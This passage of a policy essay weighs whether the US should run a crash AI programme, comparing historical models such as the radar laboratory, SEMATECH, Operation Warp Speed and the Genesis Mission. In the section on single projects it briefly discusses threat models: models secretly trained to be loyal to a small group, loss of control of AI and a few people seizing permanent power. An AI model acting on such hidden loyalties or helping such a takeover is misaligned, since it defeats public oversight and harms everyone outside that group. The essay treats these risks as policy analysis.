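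Levin and Maas accept that governments may start sprints too early. They argue that even if nine out of ten sprints were premature, the possibility of the tenth would be worth taking seriously. That is a good reason to study the question, but a government that launched one of the nine would still have paid for a premature sprint.

### Three goals people might choose now

The four questions give quite different answers for three goals that someone might put forward today.

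| | Repairing critical software | Building one specified model | Reaching superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the science known? | Yes | Mostly | Disputed |
| Can somebody check success? | Yes, for each known flaw | Yes, with tests the developers haven't seen | No agreed test exists |
| Is there one customer? | No, there are very many operators | Yes, if one agency orders it | No |
| What is in short supply? | Coordination | Sometimes compute in one place | Probably ideas, including how to keep control |

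The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows what the software goal involves. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70% of websites, and that researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits using OpenAI and Google models. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that they scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and that somebody published a working exploit. Security agencies told operators to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

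Several security companies saw attackers try to exploit the flaws before the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one attempt four days before the patches. PHP's developers released fixes for four versions of the language. Operators then spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package, and how to tell whether it had installed.

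None of those was a research problem. AI had helped to find the flaws and the developers had repaired them, but the repairs still had to reach a huge number of machines whose owners didn't always know what was on them. A list of which hospitals, utilities and agencies ran which software, and technicians to install and check the fixes for them, would have helped far more than a bigger model.

A programme set up after such an emergency would also be too late to affect it, since the emergency lasted only days. Its purpose would be to find and repair serious flaws before they caused the next one. There are probably many left. On 26 October Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further serious flaw, this time without an emergency patch. Nobody can prove that a large program has no flaws left, so "secure the nation's software" would be a poor goal. A better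 one would be "Audit these 200 programs, repair every serious flaw we find, and have the repairs running at these organisations by June", because an inspector could check whether it had been met. As there is no single customer, the government would also have to act on behalf of operators who can't manage the work alone.

Building one specified model looks easier still. A defence agency might want a model within nine months that runs on the agency's isolated computers and reaches a set score on tests the developers have never seen. The tests have to stay secret because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they know. Apart from the secret tests, this is close to what frontier companies do all the time, and the agency is an obvious customer.

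The agency may not need a crash programme to get the capability it wants. If one company has the methods and enough spare compute, an ordinary contract will do, with a priority rating if other customers' orders would delay the work. Such a contract might be enough for some of the projects that people propose as a new Manhattan Project. Combining rival companies makes sense only if each has something essential that the other lacks, such as a method or a data set, or if no single company can free enough chips in time.

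Superintelligence is the goal most often linked with the Manhattan Project, and it is the least suited to a crash programme. The USCC's goal was too vague for anyone to check whether it had been met. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues more generally that AI is "not a discrete project with a clear endpoint". It is also unclear who the customer for superintelligence would be, or whether any customer could use it safely.

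Nor is it obvious that more money is needed. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, which IFP examines, saying that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" that work through international coordination. The signatories may exaggerate how close their companies are, but their request for a way to control the speed suggests that slow progress is not the main problem.

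Groves knew that success meant an explosion, but the director of a superintelligence project would have no equivalent test. A supporter could reply that the bomb's designers also faced deep uncertainty, and that waiting for a perfect definition would hand the lead to a rival. That might justify accepting more technical risk, but it wouldn't define the goal. The director could make the goal more manageable by choosing an intermediate target, such as a system that independently reproduces a set of research results by a certain date. With that target specified, the agency could ask whether it needed a crash programme to reach it.

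### Objections to the comparison itself

Some critics think that comparing AI with the bomb misleads people even before they choose a goal. Gibbons accepts that the analogy usefully shows how much depends on a few individuals. But a nuclear weapon does harm when a government uses it, whereas an AI model may do harm later, when members of the public misuse a product that a company has released. The history of nuclear weapons has no parallel to selling a powerful, general tool to everyone. Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with the threat of such misuse, and a race makes that harder.

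A planner can answer that copying the Army's contracts doesn't require believing that a model is like a bomb. That is a good answer for software repair, where the main product is a set of patches. It is much less convincing for a general model, because the companies would presumably want to sell the model they had helped build, and the danger Gibbons describes begins when it is sold.

The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison on economic grounds. In a Financial Times column, which he quotes in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy and writes that today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by technology companies' own cash and later by Wall Street. Its leaders have such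 large financial interests that people suspect even their safety warnings are sales talk. Tooze also repeats a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because private firms ran most of the wartime plants. The same column notes that much of the $5.5 trillion the United States spent on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996 went to contractors, who worked hard to keep the money coming. Governments therefore have long experience of buying weapons from profit-seeking companies. But DuPont could leave the atomic business without endangering its shareholders, whereas the AI companies' value depends on continuing their work. Tooze's argument doesn't rule out a programme, but it is a reason for officials to decide how they would stop one before they start it.

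In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) support a big national effort but would model it on Apollo, which was public and civilian. They think secrecy and military control would destroy public trust, and they cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet people came to fear it because of its association with weapons and invisible radiation. They also expect AGI to be more like electricity than a decisive weapon, with uses in thousands of fields, so the country that spreads it most widely will gain more than the one that invents it. Their programme would pay for education, help for small businesses, safety research, energy and shared data. It would also fund alternatives to the transformer, because private investors have concentrated heavily on that one design.

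Much of this is sensible, and the money for alternative designs would fill a gap. But Apollo's goal of landing a person on the moon and bringing them back was as definite as building the bomb. CNAS's objection that AI has no such endpoint therefore applies just as much to the Apollo comparison. Chessen and Martell describe a long-term national policy, which nobody could finish by a deadline. It would be too slow for an emergency, and too open, since the people who repair a software flaw need to keep it quiet until the fix is ready. An Apollo-style effort is the better choice if the aim is to spread AI through the economy over ten years.

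### Preparing a plan without starting a programme

A government that isn't sure about the goal can still prepare. The research organisation RAND argued for this in 2026 with a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter (*Import AI 473*, 2026) that RAND's main conclusion is that nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, so the United States should spend money now to keep its options open.

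RAND describes seven strategies the United States might eventually need. It could rely on markets and accelerate AI development, try to dominate, develop superintelligence jointly with China and other countries, or prepare for AI through looser coordination. It could also seek a verifiable worldwide halt, or stop its own most advanced work and use force if necessary to stop everyone else's. The last resort is to build hardened, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive.

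Which of these makes sense depends on unsettled questions, such as how close the danger is, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether rivals would keep to an agreement. If the danger is close, for instance, RAND favours strategies that buy time and strengthen defences. Launching a single project to reach superintelligence first would mean betting on particular answers to these questions.

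In the meantime, RAND wants investment in areas including safety research, better information about AI systems at home and abroad, and security agencies that can use AI well. It also wants "break-glass" plans, which officials write in advance and use only in a crisis. Clark thinks current US policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes. He is an executive of a frontier company, so he is hardly neutral, though here he is arguing for more caution about his own industry.

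Other RAND work points the same way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend focusing on avoiding disaster, whatever path AGI development takes, rather than on winning a race. Sytsma's *Infinite Potential* (2026) draws on 26 crisis games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from AI and identified the playbooks and capabilities they thought a government would need beforehand. The games recorded participants' opinions about what would help, which are weaker evidence than a real emergency, and they were about absorbing a shock rather than building something. But they suggest that people who have to improvise a response soon wish they had a plan.

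The Manhattan Project supports this too, because its preparations took so long before Groves arrived. A break-glass plan for software repair could complete much of the equivalent work in advance. It might name a director, include pre-drafted contracts, and list the programs to audit first. It would cost very little compared with a crash programme, and officials could rehearse it.

Plans go out of date quickly in this field, and a president with a ready-made plan may be tempted to use it when something milder would do. Keeping every option open can also become an excuse for never choosing one. A plan should therefore specify its goal and what kind of event would justify using it, and somebody should revise it at least every few months.

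### Signs that the goal was wrong

A programme can pass the four questions at the start and still turn out to have the wrong goal. One warning sign is that the figures in progress reports keep improving while the intended user still has nothing to use, as happened with ICOT's inferences per second. The equivalent in a software programme would be a rising count of flaws found, with no count of repairs that hospitals or power companies had installed.

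Another is that managers redefine success as the deadline approaches. Changing the method can be reasonable. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun when the evidence turned against it, but Oppenheimer still had to produce a bomb. If an AI programme set out to build a system that could run a research project and now promises a helpful assistant for researchers, it has changed the goal.

Companies that lend the programme their junior staff and keep their best researchers on their own products probably don't expect much from it. The same is probably true of an agency that ordered the model but keeps buying a commercial one. Officials should be especially worried if a company outside the programme releases something that already does the job, because ordinary computers overtook the Fifth Generation machines in roughly this way, and AI companies now move much faster than computer makers did in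 the 1980s.

If managers can't say what they would do with twice the budget, the work probably lacks an idea rather than money. It would be sensible to ask them about this every three months, along with what result would persuade them to stop. A director who can't name such a result shouldn't get the money for the next stage.

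## Choosing how companies and government will work together

Once officials have a goal they can check, they have to decide what kind of organisation will pursue it. The five main forms differ in who gives the orders, who owns the result and how much each company has to give up.

A single project, the merger Aschenbrenner predicted, lets one person settle disputes and lets researchers see methods their employers used to hide from one another. A central laboratory is a new site, run by a university or agency, that borrows researchers while their employers carry on as before. It can start quickly. A consortium is a joint body that companies fund and staff while staying independent, and it suits problems they all share. A government buyer keeps competition going by leaving the companies separate and paying several of them to attempt the same job. It also handles what they can't easily arrange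 themselves. Under public ownership, the government buys shares in the companies or takes them over, which gives taxpayers some of the profits and may give officials some control.

A programme can mix these forms. Groves used public factories, private operators and a central laboratory at Los Alamos, all at once.

### A laboratory with borrowed staff

The laboratory that developed microwave radar started much faster than the bomb project. Radar detects aircraft by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Shorter waves give a sharper picture and need a smaller aerial, so the equipment can fit inside an aeroplane, but in 1940 American engineers could not generate short waves with enough power. That September a British delegation brought them the cavity magnetron, which produced about a thousand times as much power at a wavelength of ten centimetres as the best American device. In mid-October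 Bush's research committee decided to set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Radiation Laboratory, as it was called, held its first staff meeting on 11 November.

The director, Lee DuBridge, began with a few dozen people, mostly physicists on leave from universities. In January 1941 their radar set on the roof detected buildings across the river, and by March they were testing one in an aircraft. By 1945 the laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people and had designed more than 100 radar systems. Manufacturers had built roughly $1.5 billion worth of equipment to its designs. The government's research contracts with MIT, most of them for this laboratory, totaled a little over $100 million.

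The laboratory left mass production to industry. For the first sets, Bush's committee divided the parts among Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Sperry and Westinghouse. Later the Army and Navy ordered equipment from manufacturers, whose engineers worked from the laboratory's prototypes. When the forces could not wait, the laboratory built a few sets by hand. In 1943, while Philco prepared to mass-produce a bombing radar, the laboratory made about 20 so that American crews could find targets through cloud that autumn.

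The Army could not widely use the SCR-584, a radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns, until more than three years after the laboratory opened. The physicists demonstrated automatic tracking of an aircraft within about six months, in May 1941. The Army tested a prototype and ordered more than 1,000 sets in April 1942. The first sets came off the production line in spring 1943, and soldiers used them in battle at Anzio, Italy, in February 1944.

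AI should have a shorter wait at that stage, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them, although running many copies takes a lot of compute. Borrowing the staff would be harder. When universities lent their physicists to DuBridge, they lost teachers, but they had no product that a rival might copy. An AI laboratory would borrow staff from companies that depend on those same people to compete. A company might lend engineers to repair public software, since it would lose little if a competitor's staff watched them work, but it would risk much more by lending the people who design its training runs. The laboratory would also start far behind unless a company supplied it with a model.

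### Two consortia in Texas

American computer companies formed a consortium in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. William Norris, the head of Control Data, brought rivals together in 1982, and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) started work the next year and soon settled in Austin. Its first ten or so members included Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Honeywell, Motorola and RCA. IBM, the largest computer maker, did not join.

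The members were supposed to lend MCC good researchers but held back their best people. So its director, Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency, turned down many of those they offered and hired mostly from outside. This probably improved the research, but it left MCC with few allies inside the member companies, whose own engineers often ignored its results. Each member paid only for the programmes it chose and had no automatic right to results from the other programmes. MCC produced patents, chip-design software, better ways of packaging chips and some small spin-off companies, but it did not give its members a lead in computing, and they voted to close it in 2000.

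Fourteen chip makers, including IBM, AT&T, Intel and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing the memory-chip market to Japan. It did better after it abandoned its first plan. Its annual budget was about $200 million, half of it from DARPA. Each company paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and many lent engineers for a year or two.

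SEMATECH's original plan was for its members to develop manufacturing methods together. IBM and AT&T contributed chip designs, but members were unwilling to share their process recipes, the detailed settings that let one factory produce fewer faulty chips than another. SEMATECH therefore turned to the companies that sold manufacturing equipment to all of them. Every member wanted better machines and could help test them without revealing its recipes. At about the start of 1993, roughly on schedule, SEMATECH reached its target of making chips with features 0.35 micrometres wide using only American equipment.

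American chip makers overtook Japan's in worldwide sales at about the same time, but not only because of SEMATECH. Washington had negotiated a trade agreement with Japan in 1986, Japan's economy had slumped, and demand was growing for microprocessors, which Intel made well. Three of SEMATECH's smaller members, Harris, LSI Logic and Micron, had left by then or were leaving. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about 9%, which suggests that SEMATECH spared them some duplicate work. That was a respectable result for an industry short of money, but in an emergency a government would want companies to do more research rather than the same amount for less money.

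An AI consortium modelled on SEMATECH could work on things that all the frontier companies need, such as protecting data centres or testing models for dangerous behaviour. It would be unlikely to train the best model, because each member would want to keep its best methods to itself.

### A government that buys

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is the most encouraging modern precedent, and it did not require companies to merge. The government announced it on 15 May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), led the scientific side, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, handled supply. They aimed to have 300 million doses by January 2021. The budget grew from about $10 billion at the start to about $18 billion by the autumn.

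Slaoui's team backed six vaccines that used three technologies. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for the body to make a piece of the virus. A viral-vector vaccine delivers such instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the piece itself. The table shows the main commitments the federal government had announced by August 2020, including some development money from before the programme had a name.

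| Company | Technology | Commitment ($ billion) | Doses ordered (million) | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 1.95 | 100 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 2.5 | 100 | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 1.5 | 100 | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | 1.2 | 300 | None |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | 100 | July 2022 |
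| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | 2.1 | 100 | None |

They backed so many vaccines to raise the chance that at least one would work. If each had a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of six would work is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. This calculation assumes that the vaccines would succeed or fail independently, which was not quite true because all six targeted the virus's spike protein. If the spike had been a poor target, they might all have failed.

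The government also bought doses in advance, on terms that suited each company. Pfizer needed a sure customer but took no American money for development. On 22 July the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna was much smaller, had never sold a product and needed cash, so the government gave it nearly $1 billion for development and trials, and then placed an order worth about $1.5 billion.

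The third technique was production at risk. A company normally waits for its trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, because nobody will buy one that fails. Under Warp Speed, factories started production while the trials were still running, and the government bore much of the possible loss. Slaoui and Perna, like Groves, overlapped stages that companies usually complete in order. But each large trial still enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers, and regulators saw the results before the public got the vaccine.

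Regulators authorised the first vaccine just under seven months after the programme began. Production was slower, and by the end of January 2021 the companies had released only about 64 million of the 300 million doses. Some of the money was also wasted. The contractor Emergent BioSolutions made vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at a Baltimore plant, and it contaminated millions of Johnson & Johnson doses with an ingredient of AstraZeneca's. As with radar, the programme relied on earlier work that money could not have sped up, in this case years of research on mRNA and related coronaviruses.

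An agency that wanted a model for repairing critical software could copy much of this. It would specify what the model has to do, keep the test questions secret and pay three companies to try to build it. It could reserve compute for all three and start preparing its own isolated computers before it knew which model would pass. Most frontier companies train transformers in broadly similar ways, so their three attempts would be more likely to fail together than three different kinds of vaccine. The agency might do better to require at least one unusual approach.

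The buyer would also have trouble interesting the companies in a contract. Pfizer's whole contract was worth about a fifth of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure every three months. A frontier company might care more about federal data, or faster access to electricity and chips, than about the fee.

### What the Genesis Mission has become

The Genesis Mission uses almost none of Warp Speed's methods. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify computing resources, 120 days to pick the first data and models, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories. It also told the secretary to set rules on who would own and sell any inventions. It did not order companies to take part or promise to buy anything from them.

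The companies' agreements are correspondingly light. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), they had either expressed interest or already had related projects with the department. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities" for further work together.

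The department also set up a consortium. In July 2026 its members included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, besides the department's own laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, and those 41 had promised more than $800 million in support (Department of Energy, 2026). According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), the consortium had about 70 participants by late November, and industry had promised $2.5 billion to the mission as a whole, mostly as compute, access to models and similar help. That sum probably overstates what the help costs the companies, because they can let scientists use a finished model for less than a customer would pay. Scientists also learn little about how a company trained a model from using it.

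Public money is harder to measure because officials quote commitments much larger than any sum Congress has specifically provided. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers research awards, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies. Some of the money is planned for later years. The Department of War, for example, expected to commit more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the trade publication GovCon Wire.

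A 2025 law provided $265 million in new money, according to IFP, with $150 million for civilian AI research at the Energy Department and $115 million for the department's nuclear weapons agency. Most of the other early funding came from the department's ordinary budgets. The first awards, of more than $320 million, drew on both sources, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

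For fiscal 2027 the president asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support the mission. A House Science Committee document describes this as money moved from the department's Office of Science, so it would not all have been new funding. Both chambers rejected the request. Wilkinson reports that a Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, and that the department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says funding limits its scale. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission.

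After a year, the Genesis Mission's main achievements are a computing platform, many partners and a long list of projects, rather than discoveries. Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The Department of Energy chose 278 in July, and GovCon Wire reports that universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. In October the total reached 297. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 larger grants, worth $159 million in total, for work such as simulating a fusion machine and designing chips for space.

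It is too early to expect discoveries from teams that the department chose in July or October. But Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", which is a sensible way to improve science but not a crash programme. IFP, which broadly supports the mission, complained before the July awards that Genesis had 26 goals where the Manhattan Project had one, and urged the department to choose fewer. In practice, Genesis is a research-funding programme with a loose consortium, so it provides little evidence about whether rival AI companies could build something together.

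### The case for a single project

Aschenbrenner would think all these arrangements too weak. His argument for merging the companies depends more on control than on speed. He assumes that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, so even a lead of months could matter. If so, he argues in Situational Awareness, a company's chief executive should not command it, just as one should not command nuclear weapons. The US armed forces could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long prevented this. Companies' governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

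He adds that a private company probably can't protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing them its top priority. Only the state can supply the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed, and he thinks this reason alone nearly justifies the project.

Aschenbrenner's most persuasive argument for a merged project is that it could slow down when necessary. If the latest safety tests give an ambiguous result, developers may want to delay the next training run by three months, but a company that waits may be overtaken by a competitor that doesn't. A merged project with a lead over other countries could give up some of that lead to be careful. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could achieve this during a year in which the situation changes every week.

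He also proposes limits. Congress should know about this project, unlike the wartime one, and the Senate might confirm its senior officials. Once the danger has passed, the companies would develop civilian uses separately, as Boeing built airliners after building bombers.

A planner can accept his worry about racing without accepting his premise about a decisive weapon. But the argument works only if the merged project has a comfortable lead and a director willing to use that lead to pause. A director appointed to beat China might find it very hard to tell the president that the team should stop for three months.

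His forecast of a merger by 2028 shows little sign of coming true. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars, but it is discussing less than $500 million for Genesis. The PHP emergency, a mild version of the kind of shock he had in mind, led to patches rather than a merger. But two years remain, and he rightly points out that American policy on Covid changed completely within a few weeks in early 2020. A plan made now should not assume that the companies will merge, but it should allow for the possibility that a frightened government will ask them to.

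### One project or several

The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. In it, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, though they say nobody should be confident about the answer.

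They doubt that merging would speed up the work overall. Combining the companies' compute should help, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer independent teams might mean fewer new ideas. A rival country might also try to disrupt the project. They don't quantify these effects, and the extra compute may well outweigh the drawbacks. Still, any estimate of the time a merger would save has to include the delays it could cause.

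Hadshar and Davidson only partly agree with Aschenbrenner that a merger would reduce racing. It would remove competition between Western companies, but teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Competition also has some good effects. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and have a reason to make safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose some of that scrutiny when it mattered most.

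They worry most about what a single project could do with its power. With no competitor, it would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everybody else would have worse AI. It would also be closely tied to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if somebody had secretly trained the models to be loyal to a small group. In the worst case, they think, this could help a few people seize permanent control of the country. Checks and balances would help, but the project would follow them as a matter of policy, whereas separate companies check one another whether they want to or not.

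It is less clear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help, but it would be a more attractive target. The government could also require and support strong security at several companies.

They also don't think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of leading companies, but more than one could remain. For instance, if the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects could split the revenue equally and both make a profit. A government that wants to be closely involved can use contracts instead of a merger.

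Forethought suggests two compromises. In the first, a central project could do only the initial, most expensive stage of training and the safety testing. It would then give several companies access to models close to the best, which they would adapt and sell. In the second, the companies could stay separate but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would address Aschenbrenner's three-month problem without a merger if the body could decide quickly and knew what the companies were doing.

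*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is much more pessimistic, but it supports the same view of mergers for different reasons. It rates a US national project as having a low risk of misuse by outsiders, but a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of locking in a bad form of government. It rates today's lightly regulated competition as equally bad on loss of control and worse on misuse, but better on war and lock-in. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. They still agree with Aschenbrenner that a central project could apply safeguards more easily, and they say more research is needed on how such a project would bring in the existing companies.

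### Shares and nationalisation

Public ownership can range from a small shareholding to a complete takeover. A recent precedent for a small shareholding is the US government's August 2025 agreement to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised to the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

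A similar stake in a frontier AI company would give the public a share of the profits, which some people would think fair if AI replaces many jobs. It would do very little for a crash programme, because a shareholder with 10% and no board seat can't order a company to show its methods to a rival or to delay a training run. The stake might even make the government a worse regulator, since any rule that hurt the company would reduce the value of the government's shares.

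Nationalisation would give the government the companies' model weights, offices and contracts, but these are not what it would most need. It would not get most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, because the companies rent them, and it could not stop researchers from resigning. It would also have to pay for the companies, probably at least hundreds of billions of dollars, before doing any new work.

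The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, has objected to government control of AI more generally. In a 2023 paper, its analyst Adam Thierer argued that a global authority to control AI would be unwise and unlikely to work, and that countries would ignore bans and pauses while their adversaries kept advancing. Thierer was writing about government regulation of AI, not government ownership. But the underlying worry, that officials would slow useful work without stopping dangerous work, applies at least as strongly to a government that runs the laboratory. The objection is weaker for a temporary programme with one narrow goal, where private companies continue all other AI work.

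### Matching the form to the goal

For either of the more manageable goals, repairing critical software or building one specified model, the best starting point is for government to act as a buyer. It can sign contracts within months, support several approaches at once, and end the arrangement easily. Software repair might also need a small central laboratory, where borrowed engineers could work on flaws that no single company is responsible for. A consortium is better for slower, shared problems. A single project is worth serious consideration only if the goal is superintelligence and officials believe that only a merger would let the developers slow down. Even then, they could try an approval body first, because separating companies after they have pooled their methods would be much harder than merging them.

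The setup times in the table are rough estimates. They assume that the government has money and legal authority, and they leave out the time needed to build anything.

| Form | Setup time | Who has control | Incentive to perform | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | Probably a year or more, with no close precedent | A director whom the government appoints | National urgency, but no domestic competitor | Slow merger, then too much power in one place |
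| Central laboratory | About a month to open, as at MIT | The laboratory's director | Urgency and professional pride | Companies keep their best people and models |
| Consortium | About a year, as with MCC and SEMATECH | The member companies together | Weak, since each hopes the others will contribute more | Members withhold whatever gives them an advantage |
| Government buyer | Two or three months, as with Warp Speed | The agency sets the target and companies choose the methods | Strong if a large reward depends on passing a test | A vague specification, or suppliers that all fail for the same reason |
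| Public ownership | Weeks for a small stake, much longer for a takeover | Existing managers under a small stake, officials after a takeover | Little change under a small stake, probably weaker after a takeover | A stake without influence, or a takeover that drives staff away |

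## Getting rival companies to share knowledge

A government can buy from companies without making them share their secrets, but any closer arrangement requires competitors to share some with one another. During the Second World War, the US government persuaded competitors to do this for penicillin and synthetic rubber, and output of both rose enormously. However, what those companies knew was easier to share than an AI company's training methods, and they still held some of it back.

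### Penicillin

Penicillin is a substance made by a mould that kills many bacteria. By 1940 Howard Florey's laboratory at Oxford could purify it, but could not make enough to test it properly, and British drug companies had no spare capacity. In the summer of 1941 Florey went to the United States for help. Officials sent him to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose scientists knew how to grow moulds in quantity.

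Researchers at the Peoria laboratory soon raised the penicillin yield about tenfold by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch. They also worked on growing the mould throughout a stirred, aerated tank instead of on the surface of shallow flasks, so that a factory could use a few large tanks rather than thousands of bottles. In 1943 they found a more productive strain on a melon from a Peoria market, and university scientists improved it further with X-rays and ultraviolet light. Because the laboratory was public and had nothing to sell, it could share all this with every company.

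OSRD's medical committee brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to meetings in late 1941. Most were reluctant, according to Gross and Sampat. Merck and Pfizer feared the mould would contaminate their other products and wanted more proof that the process worked. On 17 December a Peoria scientist described the corn steep results, and George Merck replied that if his own laboratory could confirm them, industry could make the kilogram Florey wanted.

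Each company agreed to do its own research and report its progress to the committee, which could pass the information on if the company consented. Merck and Squibb went further in February 1942 by agreeing to pool their research and production results, and Pfizer joined them in September. The committee also helped companies obtain antitrust waivers. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes the committee's role as helping information to flow without compromising potentially proprietary data. A company could therefore keep details of its own fermentation or purification process secret, and some did.

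Pfizer's most useful knowledge for making penicillin came from its years of producing citric acid by fermentation. In September 1943 it bought a Brooklyn ice factory and fitted it with 14 tanks of 7,500 gallons each, and the plant was making penicillin by March 1944. By then the War Production Board, which ran the wartime economy, was in charge of expanding production. It had approached 175 possible producers and eventually included 20 in the program. Companies paid nearly three-quarters of the plants' $30 million cost, with help from tax relief, and the government bought most of the penicillin at cost plus a profit.

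Meanwhile, nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture were trying to make penicillin synthetically, under stricter terms. Companies had to send monthly reports and let Bush inspect their records. They could patent inventions with his approval, but had to license them to the other contractors at reasonable royalties. Some chemists had promised results within months, but the problem was much harder than they expected. The synthetic program may even have slowed penicillin production, because companies hesitated to build fermentation plants that a cheap synthetic drug would make worthless. Planners could easily miss this drawback of parallel development.

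### Synthetic rubber

Before the war, the United States got more than 90% of its rubber from South-East Asia, and Japan captured most of the plantations in early 1942. That September, a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch estimated that the country would be 211,000 tons short by January 1944, even with the 578,000 tons it had in stock in July, the few imports it still expected, and no new tyres for private cars.

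Chemists already knew how to make a substitute. The German company IG Farben had developed a rubber called Buna S from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American patent rights, though the Germans had withheld much of the practical know-how. The tyre makers Goodrich and Goodyear had developed similar rubbers, and in the autumn of 1941 Standard was suing both of them.

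On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four largest tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and US Rubber) formed a patent pool for this kind of rubber, agreeing to license their patents to one another on common terms. They also agreed to share technical information. A federal agency, the Rubber Reserve Company, oversaw the arrangement.

In March 1942 the companies settled on a common recipe. Workers mixed three parts butadiene with one part styrene by weight in soapy water. They added small amounts of two other chemicals, one to start the reaction and one to stop the molecules from growing too long. The product was called GR-S, short for "government rubber-styrene". Because every plant made the same thing, a tyre factory could use rubber from any of them, and an improvement at one plant would usually work at the others.

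The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants, which rubber, oil and chemical companies ran for a fee. For much of the war, the main shortage was butadiene, which manufacturers could make from petroleum or alcohol. Making it from petroleum required equipment that refiners also wanted for aviation fuel, while making it from alcohol cost more. The alcohol plants were ready sooner and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944.

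The growth came late, as the table shows. The penicillin figures for 1941 and 1942 are upper estimates based on Gross and Sampat's monthly rates.

| Year | Penicillin (billion units) | Synthetic rubber of all kinds (long tons) |
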